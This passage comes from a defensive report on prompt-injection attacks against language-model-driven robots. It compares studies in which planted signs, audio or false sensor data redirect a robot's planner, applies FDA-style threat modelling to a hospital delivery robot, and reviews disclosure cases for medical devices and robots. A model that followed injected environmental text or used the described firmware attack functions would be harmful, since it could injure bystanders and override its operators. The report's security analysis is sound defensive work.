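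BT6 also found a built-in skill in the Go2's firmware whose name refers to attacking people, and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. If a planner can call such functions, an attacker can use what the maker built in instead of devising a dangerous movement. Antipov's article is evidence that the attack can work on a physical robot with a recent planner. Its headline describes the robot attacking a person, but the article reports no injury and gives neither the number of trials nor a success rate.

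Most of the rates above are for movement that goes against the task or safety requirements, which is one of BT6's three classes of failure. Another class is disregard of later commands. The closest measure of it comes from Nagaraja and colleagues, who recorded whether a robot did any legitimate work after it first departed from its task. This measure does not show whether the robot would obey an operator who told it to stop.

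### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Study and setting | How the attack reached the model | Amount of testing | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues: driving and drone images | Sign added to the image | More than 100 images in total | Model gives the attacker's answer | GPT-4o 71–91%; InternVL 51–67% |
| Burbano and colleagues: small physical car | Printed sign, car's camera | Photographs in varied light and positions | Model outputs "proceed" | GPT-4o 88–93%; InternVL 42–54% |
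| Burbano and colleagues: simulated drone flight | Sign in the simulated scene | Repeats of one flight path | Drone lands on the hazardous roof | 92% |
| Dorzhiev: simulated wheeled robot | Text from a label | 100 runs per version on each of five models | Robot drives to the wrong zone | 0–100%, mean 83.5% |
| Dorzhiev: same robot, audio | One synthetic recording per version | 30 runs per version, one model | Robot drives to the wrong zone | 97–100% |
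| Dorzhiev: same robot, lidar | False readings on the internal network | 30 runs per pattern, one model | Robot turns or stops as intended | 100% |
| Samarakoon and colleagues: photographs of a real table | Printed note in the photograph | 5,670 trials, including controls | Plan names the attacker's item and basket | GPT-4o 27.0%; Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4%; Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0% |
| *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*: simulated scenes | Text embedded in the scene | 3,957 task-scene combinations, six models | Harmful instruction passes the planner's safety check | Qwen3-VL 75%; GPT-4o 59% |
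| *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*: three simulated environments | False entries in the state text | Comparison with three other attacks | Planning and final state, scored separately | Gains over other attacks of up to 89.32% (planning) and 43.69% (execution) |
| Nagaraja and colleagues: simulated kitchen | Text added to the task or observations | Five runs per injection condition, GPT-4o-mini | Share of the attacker's actions completed | Unwanted actions, with spread between robots |
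| Antipov on BT6: physical Unitree Go2 | Camera and microphone | No trial count | Visible change in behaviour | Aggressive movement, no rate |

GPT-4o's results in this table range from 27% in the basket task to 59% in the benchmark of harmful instructions and 71–91% in the CHAI image tests. The experiments differed in their tasks, scoring and attacker preparation. Burbano and colleagues tuned their signs by testing them on GPT-4o, while Samarakoon and colleagues wrote one set of notes for all three models and averaged the results.

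An average success rate can understate the danger, because an attacker has no reason to choose notes at random. Llama-3-8B followed Dorzhiev's three versions of the note in 0%, 100% and 100% of runs. The average is 67%, but an attacker who could try all three would quickly find one that worked in every run.

It also helps to write the probability of an injury as a chain:

P(injury) = P(exposure) × P(reading | exposure) × P(changed plan | reading) × P(completed act | changed plan) × P(injury | completed act)

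Here "exposure" means that a robot encounters hostile text or speech, and each later term is the probability of an event given the events before it. The experiments set the first term to 1 because the researchers plant the attack themselves. Studies that insert text directly into the model's input also set the second term to 1. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound, since a real camera would misread some signs. The bound applies only to the wording and model they tested, and a more skilful attacker might succeed more often.

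The tests with photographs estimate the second and third terms together, and comparing planning with execution helps estimate the fourth. None of these experiments estimates the last term, which depends on the robot's weight and speed, who is nearby, and whether a separate controller limits force. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues, who surveyed 58 attack studies, argue that success in the model's text output is not a sufficient measure.

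A robot may query its planner many times as it passes a sign. If the planner had an independent 5% chance of obeying the sign at each query, the chance that it would obey at least once in 20 queries would be 64%. But successive views of the same sign are not independent, because a model that ignores the sign once will often ignore it again. A later correct decision may also cancel an earlier mistake before the robot has moved far.

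### Newer and larger models

Size alone does not seem to protect a model. In Dorzhiev's tests, Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), was as vulnerable as a model with about 4 billion and more vulnerable than two models with 7 and 8 billion. The comparison includes few models, and they differ in training as well as size, so it can't show that larger models are generally more vulnerable.

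Better perception can help the attacker, because a model must read a sign to follow it. Signs that worked on one set of images also worked on new images more reliably with GPT-4o than with InternVL, and Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better text recognition.

A ranking from one test may not hold in another. A Qwen3-VL model was by far the most resistant of three in the basket task, but a Qwen3-VL model was more vulnerable than GPT-4o in the benchmark of harmful instructions. The two studies may have used different sizes of Qwen3-VL. Even so, a robot maker could not safely choose a planner based on only one of these results.

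There is less evidence on whether newer models resist injection better. Most of the models with measured rates date from 2024 or 2025; DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the main exception. The Black Hat demonstration used a planner that Google DeepMind had released weeks earlier, which shows that recent models can still be vulnerable. But without trial counts, we can't tell whether version 2.0 was harder to inject than 1.6. Measuring the difference would require testing successive versions of one model with the same signs, tasks and scoring.

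### Injuries outside tests

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an injury from environmental injection outside a test. The studies above report none, and most of them used simulators or photographs. When Burbano and colleagues tested their physical car, they made sure no people were present.

Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that the number of papers on a type of attack reflects researchers' interest and should not be used to estimate how often incidents occur. Estimating how often they occur would require at least the operating hours of robots whose planners read text or listen to bystanders, and a count of the hostile instructions those robots encountered. These experiments provide neither figure.

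The experiments show that injected text can change the plans of many models, and in simulation a changed plan can lead to a dangerous act. The demonstrations with the Go2, and the spoken injection that Qu and colleagues used against a commercial Unitree humanoid, show that attacks can also affect physical products. It is therefore reasonable to treat injury as possible, although its probability for any particular robot is unknown.

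The lack of recorded injuries is only weak reassurance, partly because few such robots work among the public and investigators might not recognise an injection. Dorzhiev points out that false lidar readings leave consistent logs, in which the robot's movement looks like a justified response to an obstacle. A misleading sign could be just as hard to trace if somebody removed it after the accident and the robot had not saved its camera images and the planner's input. The maker might then record the event as an ordinary navigation error.

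## Threat modelling: deciding what an attacker can control

Nobody knows how often people will try to mislead a hospital robot, but its maker still has to decide what to protect it against. Medical-device makers handle a similar uncertainty with threat modelling, a structured way to work out who could attack a product, how, and with what result, and then choose a response. In its February 2026 guidance, FDA recommends threat modelling throughout design and asks makers to include the results in their applications. Makers may use any method if they explain why they chose it.

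The *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) is a practical introduction. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC) wrote it with FDA funding after a series of training courses, but it is not FDA policy. Its method is to ask four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good job.

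One of the playbook's examples is a fictional ankle monitor that a patient wears at night. The monitor only takes readings, but a phone app can erase its data and replace its firmware, and the app exchanges data with a cloud service. A diagram of these connections shows that an attacker might reach the monitor through the patient's phone.

### What goes into a threat model

FDA wants the threat model to cover the whole "medical device system", which includes the hospital networks, other devices and update servers that the device connects to. A simple thermometer may need little analysis if it has no connections, but it needs much more if another machine relies on its readings to control something critical to safety.

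The threat model should also cover the product's whole life. Risks can enter through suppliers, in the factory, at installation, through other devices, during maintenance and at disposal, and FDA warns that a traditional safety assessment might overlook them. For a robot, the threat model should cover everything from the company that supplied the language model to the discarded machine, which may still hold maps of the wards and keys to the network.

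Makers should also state their assumptions. In FDA's example, hospital networks are inherently hostile, so a maker should assume that an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop and replay packets, the small units in which computers send data.

A maker who writes that a device must be on a secure network transfers risk to the hospital without saying which threats the hospital needs to stop. MITRE and MDIC call this "silent" transfer of risk. It would be better to tell the hospital, for example, that an administration page has no limit on password guesses and that a firewall should restrict access to it. A robot maker would make the same mistake by writing "use only where signs are trustworthy" in the manual.

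FDA asks the maker to trace each threat to a control and each control to a test. The maker has to supply evidence that each control works against the threat in the model, and to state how independent the testers were of the designers.

### A 60 kg robot in a hostile corridor

Suppose the robot on the errand to room 12 weighs 60 kg and carries medicines in a locked drawer. It plans with a language model, reads signs, listens to speech and calls lifts over the hospital network.

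If an adversary controls that network, the maker has to protect the messages between the robot, the lifts and the task queue. But Samarakoon and colleagues point out that text in a robot's view can hijack its planning without access to its software or network. The equivalent assumption for this robot is therefore that an adversary controls any text or speech it perceives, which extends FDA's reasoning to a channel the guidance does not discuss.

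The network adversary can alter, delete and replay messages, and someone in a corridor can do much the same with signs by changing the words on a notice, taking down a real warning, or moving a genuine wet-floor sign to a dry corridor. Network protocols can detect altered and replayed packets, but a robot can't tell a bare wall from one that has lost its warning sign, so its safety can't depend on a sign being there.

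The delivery robot should still use signs, but nobody should get hurt if one of them is false or missing. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a test with a robot arm in which a user asked for a toy rabbit to be put in a box, unaware of a handwritten warning that its paint was wet. An unprotected agent based on GPT-4o ignored the warning. In a second test, words in a nearby artwork made the agent refuse a legitimate request. The researchers' framework responded correctly both times, but two demonstrations are little evidence of its reliability.

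Someone standing next to a patient could do harm without a robot, but injection gives that person more abilities. The robot can open doors and drawers that the attacker can't, and a notice goes on working after its author has left. The assumption may therefore be less pessimistic than it seems, although someone who posts a notice has to enter the building and may appear on a security camera, while a network intruder can work from another country. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) presents a threat model of a language-model robot that leaves out physical destruction and attackers with the resources of a state, and a hospital could reasonably do the same.

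The table applies the assumption to the robot's main entry points. The controls are examples.

| Entry point | Attacker | Asset | Possible harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task queue | Someone with a stolen staff login | The current task | Medicine goes to the wrong patient | Stronger login, log of every change |
| Signs, labels and notes | Anyone who can enter the corridor | Route and speed | Collision or late medicine | Signs can slow or reroute the robot, but can't speed it up or open the drawer |
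| Speech and loudspeakers | A visitor, or someone who plays a recording | The current task and movement | Collision or a stranded robot | Any voice can stop the robot; other orders need a staff badge |
| Lift messages | An intruder on the hospital network | The robot's record of floors and doors | Robot drives into people or closing doors | Authenticated messages, checked against the robot's own sensors |
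| Database fields and web pages | Someone who can edit them | The plan | Robot enters a restricted area | Retrieved text can't change limits on movement |
| Saved notes | Anyone whose words the robot stored | Later tasks | The same error recurs for weeks | A source and expiry date for each note |
| Model and software supply | An intruder at a supplier or update server | Every robot | Many robots misbehave at once | Signed updates, release in stages |
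| Service port and drawer | A thief or dishonest technician | Medicines and stored keys | A patient misses a dose | Closed port, badge for the drawer |
| Disposal | The buyer of a discarded robot | Maps and network keys | Attack on robots still in use | Erasure, different keys for each robot |

The task queue and the signs correspond to the two channels that Nagaraja and colleagues tested on simulated kitchen robots. Researchers have studied saved notes much less. Liu and colleagues found that only 2 of their 58 attack records directly covered memory and other background text, even though a planted note can influence many later tasks.

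Suppose the threat is a posted notice that makes the robot speed up near people. The control might be a separate motion controller that caps the speed whatever the planner requests. To test it, testers could send the controller a plan that contains an excessive speed and check that the wheels stay below the cap. This would be a better test than posting notices and watching the robot, because the result wouldn't depend on a notice's wording, and testers could never try every wording. A caution from MITRE and MDIC applies to both tests: passing shows only that a device resisted the threats that testers tried, in the way they tried them.

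### A sign has no sender

Authentication appears in several rows of the table. In FDA's usage, a device authenticates information when it can prove that the information came from a known, trusted source and that nobody altered it on the way. The hospital's task server could attach a cryptographic signature to each job. If an intruder changed "room 12" to "room 21", the signature would no longer match and the robot would reject the job. For critical messages, FDA also recommends protection against replay, such as a number that the system uses only once.

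The robot's camera can record the words on a printed notice but can't establish who wrote them, because the notice has no account, key or network address. The hospital could put signed QR codes on its official signs to prove that it issued the text, but someone could still photograph a code and print a copy for another corridor. If the signed text included a location, the robot could reject that copy, but it would still accept last week's wet-floor sign in the right place. Improvised warnings, like the handwritten note about wet paint, would have no code. Speech has a similar problem, because a recording can imitate an authorised voice.

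Authentication is not sufficient on the network either. The FDA notes that a cryptographic check can show that data is unaltered, but not that it is valid. Nagaraja and colleagues trace an attack in which a cloud-hosted planner consults an outside knowledge base that contains a false rule about obstacle avoidance. The planner fetches the rule directly, so the robot's own server cannot log the exchange or check the text.

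FDA recommends that devices check the format of ordinary data and, where appropriate, confirm that values fall within safe limits. This works for a speed or a dose, but a sentence has no safe range, and a harmful one can be grammatical, polite and relevant to the task.

The robot often can't tell who wrote a text, so its maker has to decide what the text may change. Liu and colleagues call this "semantic authority". It covers which skills a piece of environmental text may invoke and whether it can alter safety rules. The maker can also follow FDA's recommendation that, where an unauthenticated command could lead to harm, the device should require a deliberate physical action as well, such as pressing a switch. The delivery robot could keep its drawer locked until a nurse pressed a button on its body, whatever the planner had read.

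MITRE and MDIC give a rule of thumb that a control is probably weak if it is hard to threat-model. Their example is user-chosen passwords, which may be easy to guess, reused on another site or given away to a fraudster. Training a planner to ignore planted instructions looks weak by this standard, because nobody can list all the wordings that would defeat it. A switch on the drawer has fewer ways to fail, and engineers can describe most of them in advance.

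### Exploitability instead of probability

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the safety risks of medical devices, a maker combines the severity of each possible harm with its probability. For a worn wheel bearing, the maker can estimate the probability from tests and repair records. FDA says that neither historical data nor modelling can quantify the likelihood of an attack, so the maker instead assesses exploitability, meaning how readily an attacker could use a weakness.

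The difference is clearest for rare software faults. A fault that appears only occasionally in normal use may be an acceptable safety risk, but FDA points out that an attacker might look for such a fault and find a way to trigger it continuously.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 40 trips a day, and on one trip in 10,000 it passes an unusual label that makes it speed up when it should slow down. The fault would appear about once in 250 days. An attacker who discovered the cause could print the label and post it on the robot's usual route, and the fault might then appear on all 40 trips. The software would be the same, but the original estimate would be too low by a factor of 10,000.

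FDA therefore recommends a security risk assessment alongside the safety one. Both can cover the same physical event. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that fails to see an obstacle, which is a safety failure if the cause is an ordinary perception error and also a security failure if someone placed a pattern to cause the error.

*Principles for medical device security* (2023), usually called TIR57, gives guidance on managing security risk within the ISO 14971 process. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) first published it in 2016. According to MITRE and MDIC, TIR57 recommends separate processes for safety and security risk so that makers also manage security harms unrelated to safety, such as data theft.

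ANSI/AAMI SW96, published in 2023, turned this kind of guidance into requirements. TechNation (2023) describes it as the first consensus standard with specific requirements for managing security throughout a product's life. A summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists threat modelling, verifying that each control works, judging the overall remaining risk, and monitoring for new threats after sale. FDA says a report of the kind described in TIR57 and SW96 should be sufficient for the security risk management part of an application.

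Each assessment has to take the other into account, because a control that reduces one risk can increase another. If anyone can stop the robot by shouting, a bystander can prevent a collision, but a prankster can also interrupt a delivery of urgent medicine. Letting only staff with badges stop the robot would prevent the prank, but a patient in its path could no longer stop it either. A maker would probably accept the risk of interrupted deliveries to avoid collisions, and the threat model should record why.

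To judge exploitability, the maker asks what access, knowledge and equipment an attack needs. Huang and colleagues sort attackers into those who know the whole system, those who know parts of it (such as which language model it uses), and those who can only give it inputs and watch what it does. An attacker using a printed notice needs a printer, access to a corridor and perhaps some knowledge of the robot's work. False lidar readings moved a simulated robot in all of Dorzhiev's runs, but that attack requires access to the robot's internal network. An attack that succeeds more often in the laboratory can therefore be less exploitable.

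An attack's success also depends on physical conditions. In a simulated city, *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how the success rate changed with the size, rotation and viewing angle of the text. Against a Claude 3.5 model, the rate fell from 72% when the camera faced the text to 18% at an angle of 60 degrees. The attack never worked on that model at the two smallest text sizes.

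Such figures don't show that small or slanted notices will continue to pose little risk. The paper attributes the lower success with rotated text to the models' limited ability to read it, and newer models read better. FDA warns that exploitability is likely to increase over a device's life. Before a device goes on sale, its maker should either assume the worst case or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life. A robot maker who relied on a planner's difficulty reading such notices would have to redo the assessment after every model upgrade.

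Existing scoring systems are a poor fit for attacks that use signs. MITRE's branching questions for applying the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to medical devices include one about where the attacker must be. The system's options are a network, an adjacent network, local access to the computer and physical access to the device. Someone who tapes a notice to a wall needs none of these in the usual sense. MITRE and MDIC also warn that teams can manipulate a score to get below a threshold, so they advise against using the score alone to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

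Exploitability describes what an attacker could do, not whether anyone wants to do it, so a maker can't use it to compare the expected number of injuries from injected notices with the number from worn bearings. A maker can still use it to identify which weaknesses an ordinary visitor could exploit.

### Four views of the same robot

FDA asks makers to present the system's security in at least four "architecture views", which are diagrams with explanatory text. The views cover the global system, harm to multiple patients, updating and patching, and security use cases. A maker who thinks one doesn't apply should explain why.

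The global system view shows the device and all its internal and external connections. Nagaraja and colleagues drew a similar diagram for a wheeled robot that works with a nearby server and a cloud-hosted language model. They identified six places where information enters or leaves a protected part of the system, including the user's interface, an external camera and the robot's wireless link. They applied STRIDE to each one, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action when no reliable record exists), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

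The diagram traces a sign's influence through the system. The external camera records the sign, and software turns the image into a description of the scene. The server sends the description to the cloud model, which returns a plan. The server then sends commands to the robot, and the robot moves. By this point the sign's influence has crossed four of the six boundaries, and no component in the modelled system independently checks whether the plan is safe. The analysis was done on paper for a single robot. It leaves out speech and tampering with the model's supply chain, so a hospital would have to add both to its own analysis.

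FDA also asks makers to mark whether each path in such a diagram carries data, code or commands. If the planner can obey text in the camera's picture, makers should mark the camera's path as carrying both data and commands, although an engineer would naturally mark it as data alone.

The maker should list functions that are built in but unused, and show that nobody can activate or misuse them. This would have been useful for the Unitree Go2, because the BT6 team found a skill in its firmware whose name refers to attacking people.

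The updating and patching view shows the path new software takes from the maker's server to the device, including any equipment along the way that the maker doesn't control. For the delivery robot, that path might include the hospital's Wi-Fi. If the planner runs in the cloud, the view needs a second path, because the model's supplier could change the planner without sending anything to the robot.

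Security use case views show what an attack could do during particular functions and operating states, such as start-up and standby. The delivery robot would need views for riding a lift, opening the drawer and losing its connection, among others. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that a robot without a fail-safe might keep executing its last command indefinitely after an attacker jams the wireless link. That command might be dangerous at the door of a crowded lift even if it would be harmless in an empty corridor.

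### One notice, many robots

The multi-patient harm view covers attacks that compromise several devices at once. FDA's example is bedside monitors that all restart together, when there are too few staff to watch every patient. For robots, the closest equivalent is a single prompt injection that works across a fleet of robots that share a model.

Random faults rarely affect several robots at once. Suppose a hospital has 20 delivery robots, and each independently develops a serious steering fault on one day in 1,000. The probability that at least five do so on the same day is about 1 in 65 billion. This calculation doesn't apply to a notice containing a prompt injection, because the robots' failures are not independent. If a notice outside the pharmacy misleads one robot, it may well mislead the next four that pass.

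An attacker could put the text in a database entry that all the robots consult, or in notes that they share, instead of posting a notice where every robot will see it. The attack could also cause harm without a collision. If all 20 robots stopped, nurses would have to deliver the medicines by hand, and some patients might get theirs late.

FDA recommends designing a system so that an attacker who fully compromises one device can't obtain the keys to the others. A robot maker can follow this advice by giving each robot its own passwords and encryption keys, but giving each robot its own planner is much harder. An attacker who rents one robot, or pays for access to the same model, can test notices in private until one works, much as the designers of the CHAI signs did, and then post it in a hospital.

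The maker should treat an injection that works on one robot as a threat to the whole fleet, unless there is evidence of differences that would stop it from working on the others. The injection may fail on another robot because the lighting, camera height, tasks or standing instructions differ. A hospital could also buy robots with different planners, but each one would need testing and maintenance.

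This affects how the maker ranks threats. In an example from MITRE and MDIC, a threat to a sensor rates low for the number of people affected because each device serves one patient. The same reasoning would badly understate the threat from a notice that works on 20 robots, or on every robot of that model in every hospital. FDA asks makers to explain how a system defends against or responds to attacks of this kind. For the delivery robots, the explanation should include who can stop the whole fleet, how quickly they can do it, and how the medicines would then reach the wards.

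## Coordinated disclosure: from insulin pumps to humanoid robots

A threat model contains only the attacks its authors thought of, and makers learn about many others from outside researchers. In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the maker about a flaw before they publish it. Medical-device makers took years to accept this practice, and some robot makers still refuse it.

### Five medical cases

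In August 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with type 1 diabetes, told the Black Hat conference that he could control his own insulin pump by radio. The pump accepted commands from any transmitter that used its serial number. Radcliffe withheld the maker's name at first, but later that month identified Medtronic and complained that the company had not taken him seriously. Medtronic replied that it knew of no deliberate attack outside a laboratory in more than 30 years of wireless medical devices. Two members of Congress then asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to examine how FDA handled such risks.

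Medtronic recalled 11 models of its MiniMed pumps in June 2019. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) explains that no update could remove the risk. Patients waiting for a replacement were left with advice such as keeping the serial number private.

Billy Rios, another independent researcher, found that Hospira's LifeCare pumps, which deliver painkillers and other drugs, accepted changes over a hospital network without a password. Rios reported this to the US government in May 2014 and suggested that Hospira check its other pumps. By his account, the company was not interested. In spring 2015, after about a year without public disclosure, a second researcher, Jeremy Richards, independently found some of the same flaws and published them. The FDA warned hospitals on 13 May 2015 that an intruder could cause a pump to give too much or too little of a drug, and advised them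 to isolate the pumps from the internet and untrusted networks.

Disclosure went much better for the Animas OneTouch Ping, an insulin pump with a radio remote control. Radcliffe, by then at the security company Rapid7, found that the remote sent commands unencrypted and that an attacker could imitate it. He reported this to Animas, a Johnson & Johnson company, in April 2016. In October, Johnson & Johnson wrote to about 114,000 patients in the United States and Canada. It called the risk extremely low but explained how to turn off the radio link or limit the size of a dose. The company did not repair the pumps already in use, but patients could protect themselves as soon as they learned of the flaw.

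Between those two dates, the security start-up MedSec went public without first telling the manufacturer about flaws it had found in St. Jude Medical's pacemakers and defibrillators and in Merlin@home, the bedside transmitter that communicates with them. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bet on a fall in St. Jude's share price and then published a report on 25 August 2016. MedSec's pay depended partly on the profits from that bet. It said it had not gone to St. Jude first because it expected the company to ignore the problem or sue.

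St. Jude's shares closed about 5% lower that day. The company denied the claims and sued both firms for defamation. University of Michigan researchers disputed part of the evidence, while consultants hired by Muddy Waters confirmed other parts. On 9 January 2017 FDA announced that the transmitter did have a flaw that could let an intruder drain an implant's battery or deliver inappropriate shocks, and St. Jude released a patch. A firmware correction for the pacemakers followed in August.

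The Contec case of January 2025 shows that manufacturers still do not always cooperate. An anonymous researcher reported flaws in Contec's CMS8000 bedside monitor to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates disclosures in the United States. CISA and FDA warned that the monitor's software contained a backdoor and could send patient data to an outside address. There was no working patch, so FDA told hospitals to unplug the network cable, turn off wireless functions, and stop using any monitor that depended on a remote connection. In 2022, CISA had published other flaws in the same monitor and noted that Contec had not answered its messages.

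### Why makers changed their minds

Several pressures that came together around 2016 turned device makers from hostility to cooperation. One was a change in US copyright rules. Copyright law restricts breaking the digital locks on software, so researchers had risked lawsuits even when they tested devices they had bought. An exemption for good-faith security research took effect in October 2016 and covered some medical devices, provided no patient would use them.

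The FDA also gave device makers a reason to cooperate. Its December 2016 guidance recommended that they adopt a disclosure policy, and offered relief from some reporting duties to those that fixed flaws and informed users promptly. FDA staff later encouraged makers to bring their devices to hacker conferences, where researchers could test them with the makers' engineers present. Section 524B has since required makers of cyber devices to have a plan for coordinated disclosure.

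The St. Jude affair probably changed some minds too, because it showed that a researcher who expected a lawsuit could find a more profitable outlet. It also gave makers a reason to distrust researchers. It is harder to judge whether the affair helped patients. They got a patch in less than five months, which compares well with Hospira's record, but until then they knew their implants might be vulnerable and could do little about it.

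### Eighteen warnings and no reported injuries

Menon reviewed 18 cybersecurity communications that FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025. The communications describe exploitable flaws, not attacks on patients, although the review's title refers to "breaches". Menon classes 17 of the 18 as high severity, without using a formal scoring system. FDA says it received no reports of patient injuries or deaths linked to these flaws.

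The review describes a surge in warnings, from 4 in 2013–2017 to 14 in 2018–2025, but FDA issued 13 of those 14 by September 2022 and then only one in more than two years. Seven of the 18 warnings concern products from two companies, Medtronic and St. Jude (later Abbott). The number of warnings therefore depends heavily on which devices researchers examine and when FDA decides to issue one. The table also omits FDA's July 2015 warning that urged hospitals to stop using another Hospira pump, the Symbiq.

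The absence of reported injuries is some evidence that few people have had the skill, the opportunity and the wish to injure someone this way. Working attacks on insulin pumps have been public since 2011, and hundreds of thousands of people have worn vulnerable devices. If criminals had often tried to injure strangers with these attacks, somebody would probably have noticed a case by now.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on noticing. If attacks injure people independently at a rate λ per person per year, the probability of seeing no injuries among n people in a year is about

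e^(−λn)

If injuries occur independently at a rate of λ per patient per year, the probability that n patients go a year without one is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so a year without an injury gives a 95% upper bound on λ of about 3/n. The pacemakers in the August 2017 warning were in about 465,000 patients, so a year without an injury among them would give a bound of about 6 injuries per million patients a year. This assumes that investigators would recognise every injury. If they recognised only one in ten, the bound would rise to about 65 per million.

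They would probably miss some. Menon notes that an attack on GE Healthcare's monitoring systems could pass for normal network traffic. Lung (2026), in *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, points out that older and smaller medical devices often lack the processing power or battery life to run software that records evidence of an intrusion. A patient who dies after an insulin overdose may appear to have made a dosing mistake.

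Injury reports about individual devices would also miss harm from disruption to the hospital as a whole. Lung cites research that found that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose at hospitals after data breaches, enough to cancel about a year of progress. Security measures introduced after the breaches may have slowed the staff down. The finding is only an association, and the breaches exposed records rather than hijacking devices.

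The medical record is even weaker evidence about robots. Someone who interferes with an insulin pump almost certainly means to hurt its user, and people who want to injure strangers may be rare. Pranksters are common, though, and one who tapes a misleading notice to a wall just to see a robot do something silly could injure a passer-by without intending to.

### Robot makers and their researchers

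The closest robot equivalent to the medical cases is Aethon's TUG, which delivers medicines and supplies in hospitals. In December 2021 the security company Cynerio found five flaws in the system that controls the robots. Hundreds of hospitals used TUGs, which open doors and ride lifts unassisted, and an attacker could have controlled them remotely (Cynerio, 2022). According to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*, Cynerio worked with Aethon through CISA from January 2022, and the patches were ready when Cynerio announced its findings in April. HHS's *ICS Advisory* (2022) lists every version of the control server before version 24 as affected, so hospitals could check their version number to see whether they still had the flaws.

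Unitree's record is more mixed. In May 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre contacted the company about UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of four of its models. The flaw could give an attacker complete control of a robot, which could then pass the attack to others nearby. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that Unitree stopped replying in July, so the researchers published the flaw on 20 September, while it was still present. Nine days later Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

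Robot owners can be as hard to reach as makers. Makris and Finisterre had also tried to warn a British police force that was testing a Unitree Go2, but got no answer.

Unitree responded very differently a year later to UniBLEed, Olivier Laflamme's name for a new set of flaws in the G1 EDU humanoid. One flaw was that Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree added the missing check in July 2026, the month before Laflamme published. The check blocked the attack as he had demonstrated it, and owners didn't have to install anything.

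The robots' own firmware took longer to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not find a confirmed fixed version. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Laflamme said Unitree released one on 1 September, though he had not tested it. Laflamme praised Unitree's security team, which had responded quickly, and earned $6,700 in rewards for his reports.

Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has coordinated two advisories on Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams, and neither reports a solution. The later one, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, credits three Spanish researchers with finding three flaws, which INCIBE rated 7.7 to 8.7 out of 10 for severity. One flaw let anybody on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it and trigger its emergency stop, and another could stop the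 real operator from regaining control. The earlier advisory covers three other flaws, one of them rated 9.2.

The table compares how long users waited for any protection, including advice they could act on.

| Case | Start | First protection | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic insulin pump | Radcliffe's talk, August 2011 | Recall, June 2019 | Almost 8 years |
| Hospira LifeCare | Private report, May 2014 | Advice to isolate the pumps, May 2015 | 1 year |
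| Animas OneTouch Ping | Private report, April 2016 | Letter with workarounds, October 2016 | About 6 months |
| St. Jude transmitter | Muddy Waters report, August 2016 | Patch, January 2017 | 4½ months |
| Contec CMS8000 | Private report, date unknown | Advice to disconnect, January 2025 | Unknown |
| Aethon TUG | Report through CISA, January 2022 | Patch, by April 2022 | About 3 months |
| Unitree, UniPwn | Private report, May 2025 | Promise of updates, September 2025 | More than 4 months |
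| Unitree, UniBLEed | Private report, date unknown | Cloud fix, July 2026 | Fixed before publication |
| Vision 60, 2026 flaws | INCIBE advisory, July 2026 | None by early December 2026 | More than 4 months |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't show whether robot makers are slower on average. A database launched on 2 December 2026 gives a broader view. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, compiled it with help from the security firm VicOne. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., 127 of the database's 255 records on robots (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of records on AI software.

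Makers may have fixed some flaws without announcing it, so the true share of flaws with a fix is probably higher than half. But a fix is of little help to an owner who can't find out that it exists. By the group's own assessment, 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety.

### Thirty-eight flaws in seven hours

Disclosure depends on people having time to handle each report, and AI is shortening that time. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gave an AI agent the names of three consumer robots: a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a window cleaner. The agent looked for ways to connect to each robot, tested for weaknesses and wrote attacks to confirm them. A human operator guided it and intervened when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud servers.

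The team found 38 flaws in about seven hours. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by a co-author, lists 16 as critical, 14 as high, 6 as medium and 2 as low. The most dangerous flaws affected movement. Someone nearby could send motor commands to the exoskeleton without a password, or turn off the suction that holds the window cleaner to the glass. The lawnmowers all shared one set of credentials, which gave access to 267 connected machines.

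The paper estimates that human experts would have needed 33 hours for this work, which makes the agent about five times faster, although the abstract says the work would previously have taken months. A separate human team needed about five hours to get similar results on the exoskeleton. The researchers scored the severity of the flaws themselves, did not confirm two of the exoskeleton flaws with a working attack, and saw one of the window cleaner's flaws only once. Several authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent. A fivefold gain still matters if one person can run several agents at once, and models have improved since the study.

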